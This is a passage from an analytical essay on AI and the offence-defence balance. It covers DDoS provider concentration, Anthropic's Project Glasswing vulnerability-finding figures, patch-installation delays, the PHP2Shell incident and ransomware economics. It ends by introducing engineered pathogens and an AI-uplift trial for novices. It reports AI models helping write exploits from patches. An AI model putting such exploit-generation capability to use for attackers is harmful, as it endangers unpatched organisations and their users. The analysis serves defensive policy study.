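A defence that many sites share can fail for all of them at once. On 21 October 2016 attackers used Mirai to flood Dyn, a company that translated website names into numerical addresses for Twitter, Netflix and many others. The sites' own servers kept running, but for much of the day many people could not reach them. Attackers still target shared infrastructure. Yoachimik describes a campaign of 13.5 million attacks in early 2025 against Cloudflare's infrastructure and hosting companies it protects, and PC Gamer's *'An unprecedented bombardment'* (2026) reports that Aisuru and Kimwolf also struck Cloudflare's infrastructure in December 2025.

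A provider can fail without being attacked. On 18 November 2025 an error in Cloudflare's own systems made ChatGPT, X and many other sites unavailable or unreliable for about three hours. If each of the 10,000 customers in the earlier example had no protection and went offline whenever it was under attack, each would be offline for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. With a provider that blocks every attack but fails for three hours a year, each would be offline for only those three hours. Total downtime would fall by 97%, but all 10,000 sites would be offline at once, instead of about 100 at a time.

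That is a very good bargain for an online shop. It is worse for services that stand in for one another in an emergency, such as a city's hospitals, because when one hospital cannot book patients in, the others may be unable to either. The hospitals could use different providers, at some extra cost, or keep a way of working without the internet.

The companies also decide whom to protect. When Mirai attacked Krebs's site in 2016, Akamai had been defending it for free. Akamai withdrew because the attack was becoming too costly and affecting paying customers, and the site stayed offline until Google took it in under a free programme for journalists. Protection costs far less now, but a site that loses its provider still has few alternatives. This market would be a poor model for people who want defences that no central body controls, because pooling works best at large scale and each record-breaking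 attack raises the capacity a newcomer needs. To promise protection against the attack of November 2025, a new company would need more than 31 Tbps of spare inbound capacity, spread across the world, before it signed its first customer.

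## Finding and repairing software flaws with AI

Once someone has written a patch, which is a corrected piece of code, every user of the program can copy it for almost nothing, as with a filtering rule. If AI helps defenders find and repair flaws before attackers find them, software should be a good case for the claim that cheap countermeasures keep a world with many distributed offensive capabilities stable.

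Project Glasswing is the largest public test of using AI to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because the safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. These organisations write and run software that much of the internet depends on, and they were given access so that they could repair their code before similarly capable models became widely available.

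Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. These are Anthropic's own figures, and outsiders could not check most of the flaws because publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

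### From a suspected flaw to a repair

Anthropic also used the model to search for flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The maintainers of these programs are often volunteers. A flaw in their code normally passes through five stages.

1. **Finding.** The model reports a suspected flaw, such as an input that makes the program crash.
2. **Confirmation.** One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report.
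3. **Disclosure.** The maintainers receive the report in private. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner.
4. **Repair.** The maintainers write, test and release a patch.
5. **Installation.** Users install the patch on their own machines.

By 22 May the model had reported 6,202 flaws that it estimated were serious, in more than 1,000 projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious. Anthropic had disclosed 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75.

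The newest counts cover flaws of every severity, so the table compares them with the May counts for all severities. The May column comes from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November column comes from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| Flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The models suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
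| Outside firms checked | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Maintainers repaired | 97 | 629 |

(The November figure for reports includes 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, which may contain false alarms.)

Over 23 weeks, the share of reported flaws with a known repair doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to 4,500. The number of reports grew by about 150 a week and the number of repairs by about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic sent them no new reports. The share of reports they answer has also fallen, from 91% in May to 71%.

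Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of repairs in May. The 90-day period had only just begun for many reports, some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and the people receiving the reports already had too much to do. The first reason no longer applied by November, when every report from May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 repairs counted by then had been for those 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known repair. Some of these may have been duplicates, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs.

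### Owners and volunteers

Organisations that own the code have repaired flaws much faster. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's own code and proposes patches, repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model that was already on sale. That is about 700 a week, or 30 times the rate for the open-source flaws. The comparison is rough, since the count comes from the product's seller and does not account for how serious the flaws were. But a company that owns the code needs no outside firm to write a report and can tell paid staff to start work the same day.

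Checking a reported flaw and its patch can take longer than writing the patch. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA reported that in the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and repaired 43 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Competition organisers know what they planted and can test whether a patch removes it. Outside a competition, a maintainer first has to decide whether a report is right, and then whether the patch would break something that users rely on.

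That work falls on very few people. Some essential projects have a handful of unpaid maintainers or none, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, now receives 70 security reports a month, up from about nine, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to disclose flaws more slowly. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average. That average can include only flaws already repaired, so it leaves out slow repairs that were still unfinished.

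Maintainers also had reason to distrust AI-written reports. A month before Glasswing began, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described inboxes full of faulty ones. Quality has since improved, at least for some projects. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but said Anthropic's were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He found reports that included a working attack especially useful, because an engineer can verify them at once.

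In October 2026 Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports a trial in which professional testers examined 97 serious findings from 48 projects and judged 85 fit to disclose, 11 genuine but already reported, and one wrong. The results were much worse for curl, a program for transferring data. Of the 34 reports its maintainers published, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and had yet to assess nine. The trial covered only findings that the model rated as serious, and projects disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Even so, the service moves the work of confirming findings from paid firms to maintainers, who have the least time for it.

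The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven AI and software companies in March 2026. Divided among the 680 projects that had received Glasswing reports by November, that would be about $18,000 each, enough to pay a programmer for several weeks. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists $4 million in donations and $35 million in Claude credits. Credits help only with work that a model can do, and the shortage is mainly of human judgement. Red Hat and IBM have announced a far larger effort, in which $5 billion and 20,000 engineers will go towards finding flaws and supplying tested patches. That would address the shortage directly if the engineers also take over repairs for projects that have nobody to do them. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that programmes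 that only find and disclose flaws, without considering whether a project can respond, are likely to fail.

### Doubts about the data

The security specialist Bruce Schneier was sceptical of the May update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" because almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. But he accepts that AI finds a great many flaws, and in November he agreed with a comment about the surge in critical ones.

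Anthropic has since made part of its record easier to check. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's details. When it later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic did not change them or invent the flaw after publishing the hash. The hashes give no information about suspected flaws that nobody has yet reviewed.

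The security company VulnCheck, which has examined this public ledger most closely, counts only 217 flaws that the ledger marks as fixed, about a third of the dashboard's 629 (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The lower count is probably incomplete, since VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic. Both counts are less than 2% of the 37,966 suspected flaws.

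VulnCheck also asks how Anthropic can claim that 94.2% of findings are valid when the ledger contains 1,654 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the valid findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. The percentage is therefore the share of findings that are real flaws, including some that may be neither new nor dangerous. Duplicates make up nearly a quarter of the ledger, so the total of suspected flaws probably also includes many repeats.

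Maintainers seem to have received many duplicate reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had sent them nearly 5,000 unchecked findings by 8 October. The November dashboard counts only 3,225, after Anthropic removed duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn. Perhaps a third of the unchecked reports were therefore duplicates or mistakes.

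VulnCheck also notes that attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Attackers may have no use for these flaws, but the number would also be low if a programme had repaired the dangerous ones before attackers could use them.

### What a head start is worth

Glasswing also tests early access, giving defenders a powerful tool before attackers can get it. Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). The public got access in June, only about two months after the launch, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse.

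A head start helps defenders only if they can finish repairs during it, and it helps more the more they finish. Mozilla could repair 271 flaws in a single release, so a two-month head start was valuable to it. The open-source projects repair 23 flaws a week, so each extra month lets them repair only about 100 more. Early access therefore most helps organisations that already have good security teams.

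It also cannot prevent attackers from using weaker models. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public that day, had found over 500 serious flaws in open-source code. Defenders cannot rely on secrecy while they work, either. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. An open-source patch is itself a clue, because attackers can read the corrected code before most users have installed it.

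### Which asymmetries AI changes

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, and considers how AI might affect each. Lohn found no single answer for the whole field. Six of the asymmetries he discusses are listed below.

| Asymmetry | How AI could help defenders | How AI could help attackers |
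|---|---|---|
| Defenders design the systems that attackers must enter. | Small organisations could configure their systems as well as large companies do now. | AI components are easy to deceive, and replacing people with them removes manual backups. |
| Defenders can use as much computing power as they can afford. | They can run the best models on all their code and records. | Attackers can search open-source code on their own machines, where no defender sees them. |
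| Defenders outnumber attackers and share what they learn. | Each organisation could have many AI defenders, all sharing their discoveries. | People with little skill could attack, each with many AI agents. |
| Attackers need only one successful campaign. | More attempts give defenders more chances to trace the attacker. | More attempts mean that defenders must stop a larger share of them. |
| Defenders must keep their systems running. | AI could predict whether a patch will cause a failure. | Attackers can tolerate unreliable tools. |
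| Many systems contain the same weakness. | Developers could tell AI to vary the code it writes. | If a few AI models write most code, they may repeat the same mistake everywhere. |

The difference between attackers and defenders that matters most for Glasswing is computing power. A company can scan a gigabyte of its own code every night, while an intruder in its network would risk detection by scanning that code there or sending it elsewhere to be scanned. This gives defenders an advantage with private code, but not with open-source code, which more than 90% of the largest American companies rely on.

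Lohn also expected AI to help more with testing and installing patches than with writing them, because writing them had not been the main source of delay. That still seems right for large software companies. But Glasswing suggests that volunteer projects face severe delays much earlier in the process, when somebody has to confirm and repair the flaws that AI finds in bulk.

### How close defenders are to finding every flaw

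The software-flaw model favours defenders once they have found nearly all the flaws. The results from Firefox suggest that the first searches fell far short of that. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find 271 flaws in version 150, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had helped it find in version 148. The earlier search could have found most of the flaws only if Mozilla had added hundreds more between the two versions. It will become clearer whether the 271 were nearly all of them when a still stronger model searches the same code. A low yield would be a good sign, and curl may already show one, since at most 15 of the 34 published reports can turn out to be real vulnerabilities.

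The trial of OSS Scanner gives another rough indication. If two people search for flaws independently, the share of one person's finds that the other had already made can be used to estimate the share of all flaws that the other has found. Of the 96 genuine flaws in the trial, at most 11 were already known, and some of those 11 only repeated other findings from the same scan. By this estimate, people had previously found no more than about 11% of the flaws then present in those projects. The sample is small, and the estimate leaves out flaws too hard for the scanner to find, but it suggests that an attacker with a comparable model would have found mostly flaws unknown to the maintainers.

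The extent to which attackers and defenders find the same flaws matters as much as how many flaws remain. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and closes a million flaws, while a weaker offensive AI finds a thousand. If both search at random and the million are 99.9% of all flaws, the offensive AI still has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defensive AI missed. If the defensive AI finds every flaw that the offensive AI does, that chance is zero.

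Some evidence suggests that people using the same AI tools find many of the same flaws. According to Poireault, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has described researchers submitting such duplicate reports. This overlap helps defenders who search first, but only after they repair what they find. Until then, an attacker whose model finds one of the 4,500 unrepaired flaws on Anthropic's list can still exploit it.

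New code adds new flaws, and AI is increasing the amount of code. Lohn thinks AI could make this code either more or less secure, so its net effect depends on both the amount of code and the number of flaws per line. If programmers using AI wrote three times as much code with half as many flaws per line, they would still add 50% more flaws than before. Defenders can search new code for flaws before anyone else sees it, which gives them an advantage. Anthropic expects these searches to eventually make software far more secure. After such a search, an attacker with the same model would find few flaws in a new program, though an attacker with next year's model might find more.

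### Removing whole classes of flaw

Developers can also make certain kinds of flaw impossible. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for a piece of data, or keeps using memory it has already released. Attackers can often exploit such an error to run their own code. In languages such as C, programmers must avoid these errors themselves, but automatic checks in memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent nearly all of them.

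By 2 November, Anthropic had made public 95 entries in the standard catalogue, about two-thirds of which were memory errors. This probably overstates their share of all flaws, because many of the scanned projects are written in C and a crash is easy to confirm. Google's experience with its Android phone software is better evidence that switching to memory-safe languages reduces these errors. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in about five years, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in memory-safe languages. They left most of the old code as it was, which avoided much of the work and risk of rewriting it. Rewriting a large program takes years and can introduce new mistakes, and few volunteer projects have the people to do it.

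The most alarming flaw in the May update was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website belongs to a particular bank. The maintainers have since repaired it. Writing wolfSSL in a different programming language would not have prevented the flaw, because the error was in how the program checked certificates, and a programmer can make that kind of mistake in any language. Anthropic's list even includes a memory error in Firecracker, which is written in Rust. Rust checks for such errors, but it lets programmers switch off some of the checks where they need direct control of memory.

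In formal verification, engineers write an exact description of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code does it. Lohn points out that even a superintelligent AI could not break such software directly. It would have to attack the assumptions behind the proof, such as the reliability of the hardware, so defenders would have much less to protect. The description can also be wrong or incomplete.

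The labour required has limited verification to small programs. The best-known example, the operating system core seL4, has about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 11 person-years, not counting the tools they had to build first. At the same rate, a program of 10 million lines would take more than 12,000 person-years, and engineers have to revise the proof whenever the code changes. AI could greatly reduce this labour if it learned to write the proofs, because a computer can check a finished proof automatically, without the human judgement that delays ordinary repairs.

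Until then, developers can verify only the most critical parts. Mozilla has used verified code for some of Firefox's encryption since 2017. The library that contains this code still appears on Anthropic's list, because of a memory error in the unverified part that sets up a secure connection.

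## Installing the repairs before attackers strike

A patch protects a machine only once it is installed. A flaw that is publicly known but not yet repaired on every machine is called an *n-day*. Because a patch gives clues to the flaw it repairs, attackers try to write a working attack, called an exploit, before users install the patch.

AI makes it easier for attackers to exploit a flaw before defenders install the repair. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a 2017 RAND study which found that turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average. They also describe a researcher who asked GPT-4 to analyse the patches for a flaw in a remote-login program and got a working exploit. Murphy and Stone add that one of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from their published descriptions and the history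 of the code. Both models are far weaker than those on sale in 2026.

A patch can also help attackers find similar flaws. In July 2025 Microsoft patched SharePoint, its file-sharing program, and days later Chinese state hackers were exploiting a related flaw that the patch did not cover. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, at least two groups used the second flaw before Microsoft repaired it and three more used it afterwards.

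### Few known flaws are exploited

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares the number of flaws disclosed with the number attackers are known to have used. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months the group counted 141 exploited flaws, or 0.23% of the year's disclosures, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. The monthly average of exploited flaws therefore rose by two-thirds, from about 11 to about 18.

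The number of flaws discovered can double while exploitation stays rare, because attackers need only a few. Many flaws are in programs that hardly anyone uses, or require access that an outsider doesn't have. A group with one reliable exploit for a popular program can use it on thousands of victims, and has little reason to build another until the first stops working. Efforts such as Project Glasswing also add flaws to the public record that attackers may never have looked for.

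Even so, if this small share stays constant, emergencies will increase as disclosures do. At 0.23%, attackers would go on to use about 12 of the flaws disclosed in January and about 25 of those disclosed in August. Defenders also don't know in advance which ones.

The counts omit attacks that nobody noticed, and they give a flaw with one victim the same weight as a flaw with a million. The 0.23% may also rise, because attackers have had less time to use the flaws disclosed in August than those disclosed in January. The group concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation, but a count of exploited flaws alone does not show whether the attackers used AI.

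### How long installation takes

The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) reports that attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of the breaches, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) gives almost the same share, 32%, for the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm.

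Installation became slower over the same period. The median time for an organisation to patch a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43, according to SecurityWeek (2026). Organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to patch. An organisation with 100 in the first year would have patched 38, and with 150 in the second year it would have patched 39. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations patched about as many flaws as before and fell behind because there were more to patch. Verizon's researchers likewise blame the patching workload more than AI-assisted attacks, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

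Mandiant's figures for attackers' speed are harder to interpret. The average time from a patch to the first exploitation was 63 days in 2018, and Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives the latest average as minus seven days. A negative average means that attackers used some of the flaws well before a patch existed, but patching can still be in time for most flaws. If attackers exploit three flaws 70 days before the patch and seven flaws 20 days after it, the average is minus seven days, yet anyone who installs patches within 20 days is safe from seven of the ten.

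Subtracting minus seven days from 43 does not show that organisations are exposed for 50 days, because one number is an average, the other is a median, and they come from different flaws and organisations. The 43 days also probably cover only the patches that organisations finished installing, since they never fully patched most of the flaws on the government's list.

A simple model illustrates how the two speeds interact. Suppose that each day users patch the same share of the machines that are still unpatched, and that attacks continue once an exploit exists. The table gives the average number of days a machine is exposed.

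| Time until half the machines have the patch | Exploit after 30 days | Exploit after 7 days | Exploit on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 38 | 55 | 62 |
| 32 days | 24 | 40 | 46 |
| 7 days | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 day | 0 | 0.01 | 1.4 |

Organisations that patch slowly are exposed for weeks however quickly an exploit arrives. Faster exploits proportionally increase exposure most for organisations that patch within about a week, which used to be good enough. Their exposure rises twentyfold, from half a day to ten days, when the exploit arrives on the first day instead of the thirtieth. This supports Murphy and Stone's warning that matching today's best defenders will not be enough for firms that lag behind in security.

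### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 a race of this kind involved much of the web. The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. PHP2Shell is the name for two flaws in PHP that could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. The dates below come mainly from *PHP2Shell* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and from Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026).

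| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August | PHP's developers receive a report of the first flaw. |
| Later in August | A second team finds the flaws independently. |
| 17 October | Decoy servers run by Amazon record the first attempts to exploit them. |
| 20 October | Details leak, two days before the planned announcement. |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches early. |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaws as exploited. |
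| About 27 October | 11.2 million PHP services have a fixed version and 32.5 million do not. |
| 29 October | US federal agencies must have protected their systems. |

The developers took 81 days to release a patch, just inside the customary 90. The PHP Foundation has only one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026), and work on the underlying memory problem, found in 2024, had repeatedly stalled. The Foundation's director said she knew of no reported exploitation before the patch. Her statement is compatible with Amazon's record if the early attempts failed.

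Researchers at the security company Calif used an AI model to help find the flaws, though a person chose where to look, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). The security firm Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said that exploiting the flaws had been at the edge of what human researchers could do until AI made it much easier. A second team found the flaws within weeks, which is another reason to think an attacker could have found them.

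Installation was quick for two days and then slowed sharply. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* (2026) reports that more than 34.4 million installations were still vulnerable on 23 October, only about two million fewer than a few days earlier. These counts rely on the version number that a server sends. Some Linux distributions repair PHP without changing that number, which makes the counts too high, but the counts also leave out more than 60 million other services that do not send a version number.

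A large part of the problem was that nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that PHP's developers no longer supported. The developers released basic repairs for some of these versions, but anyone using an older one had to upgrade, which can break a website written for the old version. PHP is also built into firewalls, phone systems and other products whose owners may not know they are running it.

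Despite all this, the damage was small. Attackers had made millions of attempts by 22 October, but about three weeks after the patch ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose owners had left the administrator's page open to the internet. An attacker needs to know how the target's particular copy of PHP arranges its memory, which is hard to learn from outside without crashing the program. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* (2026) reports that attackers managed it at least once, on a decoy server. Other break-ins may still come to light, because an attacker who copied passwords from a server's memory can use them long after its owner has patched it.

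PHP2Shell is therefore evidence for both sides. Patching left most of the identifiable servers exposed, but the difficulty of the attack protected nearly all of them. The defenders got that protection without effort or planning, and they cannot count on it next time. Others accepted downtime to avoid the risk. London's Metropolitan Police, parts of Wikipedia and even the website of Australia's cybersecurity agency went offline.

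Filters can reduce the risk while a patch is pending. Cloudflare released rules that blocked the known methods of attack and gave them to all its customers, including those on free plans. Free users of other services sometimes wait longer for protection. When WordPress, the most common program for running websites, patched a critical flaw on 17 July 2026, attacks began within hours. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) explains that paying customers got a protective filter that day, but free users had to wait until 16 August.

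### Firms that were too unprofitable to attack

Many firms with poor defences have never suffered a serious attack. Murphy and Stone argue that attacking them did not pay. Breaking in took skilled labour, few criminals had the skill, and those who did ran some risk of prison. Firms could therefore neglect security with little consequence. A UK government survey cited by Murphy and Stone found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

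Suppose a break-in at a small firm would earn an attacker $100,000 and has a 5% chance of success, so an attempt is worth $5,000 on average. The attempt takes $4,000 of skilled labour and carries a 1% risk of a punishment the attacker would pay $200,000 to avoid, which adds $2,000. The total cost is $6,000, which is more than the attempt is worth. The table shows what happens if AI cuts the labour cost to $400, and then what happens if it also makes the attacker harder to identify.

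| | Cost per attempt | Smallest gain worth pursuing at a 5% chance of success | Chance of success below which the $100,000 firm is not worth attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour | $6,000 | $120,000 | 6% |
| AI labour | $2,400 | $48,000 | 2.4% |
| AI labour and half the risk of punishment | $1,400 | $28,000 | 1.4% |

The firm's defences are the same in every row. At first they are adequate, because the 5% chance of a successful attack is below the 6% at which attacking becomes profitable. With AI labour, the firm would have to more than halve that chance to be as unattractive a target as before. Many smaller firms also become worth attacking for the first time.

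Murphy and Stone discuss four ways AI can also help defenders. It can write patches faster, but they doubt that slow patch-writing was what held most organisations back. It can review new code for flaws, although most of the code in use is already written. It can keep an inventory of a firm's machines and software. It can also spot suspicious activity on a network, and they expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage there eventually. Firms must adapt the last two uses to their systems, and those that already neglect security are the least likely to do so.

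The 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax shows why an inventory matters. In March, Equifax learned of a critical flaw in a program it used to build websites, and its staff installed the patch within days, except on one old application they had overlooked. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May and went unnoticed for 76 days, taking the records of about 148 million Americans. An earlier audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of machines, but Equifax had not acted on it. An AI that searched Equifax's network for old software might well have found the application.

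A firm might still reasonably wait until attackers take an interest in it. Murphy and Stone give three reasons against waiting. First, if many firms are attacked at once, they will all try to hire the same few security experts. Second, old systems can take years to modernise, so a firm that begins after the first attack may suffer several more. Third, much of the harm falls on people outside the firm. That harm is a reason for governments to act, but not for a firm that cares only about its own losses to spend more.

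### Has the expected wave of attacks arrived?

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is the most obvious test of the forecast, because its users want money and can attack almost any organisation. If the break-even argument is right, cheaper attacks should bring many more victims, most of them smaller than earlier victims.

The available evidence mostly predates the strongest models. In Verizon's sample, which ends in October 2025, the share of breaches involving ransomware rose to 48%, according to OffSeq's *Verizon DBIR 2026*, though this does not prove that the number of attacks rose. Meanwhile, the share of financially motivated groups among those Mandiant observed fell from 55% in 2024 to 41% in 2025. Mandiant says in Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that it does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Google's count of exploited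 flaws, which does cover 2026, rose by two-thirds, but it does not show how many organisations became victims. The forecast of a wave of attacks on small firms is therefore still unconfirmed, and the evidence from 2025 is too early to refute it.

Total ransom payments could easily mislead, because they can fall while the number of victims rises. If 1,000 victims pay $500,000 each, criminals collect $500 million. If AI leads criminals to smaller targets and 10,000 victims pay $40,000 each, they collect $400 million, 20% less from ten times as many victims. A proper test would count victims by size of organisation and include those who refuse to pay.

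Ransomware is profitable only if enough victims pay, and good backups let a victim restore its files instead. If backups reduced the share of victims who pay from 60% to 20%, an attack would bring in a third as much on average. Some attackers would then give up, so firms without backups would benefit too. Attackers have responded by targeting the backups, which Mandiant reports they now look for and delete before making their demands. Mandiant recommends keeping copies that nobody can alter or reach from the main network.

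Attackers have also become better organised. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to others, who steal data or lock files. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes the change to closer cooperation between the groups, which now arrange the hand-off in advance instead of selling access later. If a defender leaves a minor alert until the next morning, the second group may already have had access all night.

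### Making the right people pay

The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It disrupted Britain's National Health Service and cost the world more than $4 billion, though the attackers collected only about $250,000. Installing the patch promptly would have prevented most of the damage.

A firm that pays for faster patching gets only part of the benefit. Suppose that a breach would cost a firm $200,000 and its customers another $1.8 million, and that for $30,000 a year the firm could reduce the annual chance of a breach from 5% to 2%. The firm would save only $6,000 a year on average, so it would not buy the improvement, even though the firm and its customers together would save $60,000. If the firm had to compensate its customers in full, it would save the $60,000 itself and would spend the $30,000.

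Murphy and Stone propose that people should be able to sue a company that loses their data because it did not follow reasonable security practices, and that a law should define what is reasonable. They expect liability to work better on large companies, which employ lawyers to assess such risks, than on small ones. A firm worth $300,000 cannot pay $1.8 million in damages, so the threat of damages that large gives it little extra reason to be careful. For small organisations they suggest subsidised or government-run security audits instead.

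Minimum standards can set repair deadlines without anyone having to win a lawsuit. CISA gave federal agencies until eight days after the PHP patch to protect their systems, compared with the 43-day median in Verizon's sample. But a fixed deadline can become too lenient if exploits start to appear sooner. The two-week policy in the UK survey would be good if exploits took a month, but poor if they took a day. Deadlines also speed up installation only where an organisation has the staff to meet them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a growing number of urgent flaws and a capacity to repair them that is not growing, which a stricter rule would not change.

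Automatic updates deal with this shortage more directly, since one supplier does the work for all its customers. Murphy and Stone note that software hosted by the supplier gets patches faster than software that customers run themselves. However, customers give up some control, and a faulty update can make many of them fail at once. On 19 July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Attackers can also misuse the update system. In May 2026 someone published more than 700 malicious versions of a set of PHP add-ons, according to The Hacker News (2026), and a website that always installed new versions immediately could have installed one. Suppliers can limit both risks by sending an update to a small share of machines first and checking the results, but the other machines stay exposed in the meantime.

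Automatic updates work only while somebody produces them. After Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, was discovered in 2014, most websites could install the repair quickly. Owners of industrial controllers and network equipment containing the same code had to wait weeks for the manufacturer, and some manufacturers had gone out of business. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to provide security updates for a product's support period, but it cannot help owners of devices whose manufacturer no longer exists. Those owners have to replace the device or disconnect it from the internet, and they often do not know that it contains the flaw.

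## Engineered pathogens

Pathogens that someone has deliberately made or altered are the hardest test of the claim that cheap countermeasures make the number of attackers unimportant. A drone explodes once, and a traffic flood ends when the hijacked devices stop sending, but a contagious pathogen multiplies in the people it infects, so a single release can do more harm than thousands of other attacks. COVID-19 killed far more people than any nuclear weapon has, even though its fatality rate was low compared with many infections.

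### How many people have the means

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to cause a pandemic single-handedly. He added that nobody yet knew of a virus likely to cause a new one.

His forecast was about trained scientists, but AI might extend the capability to people without training. The best public evidence on this comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no filters to block dangerous biology. For eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups worked without human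 guidance on laboratory tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus.

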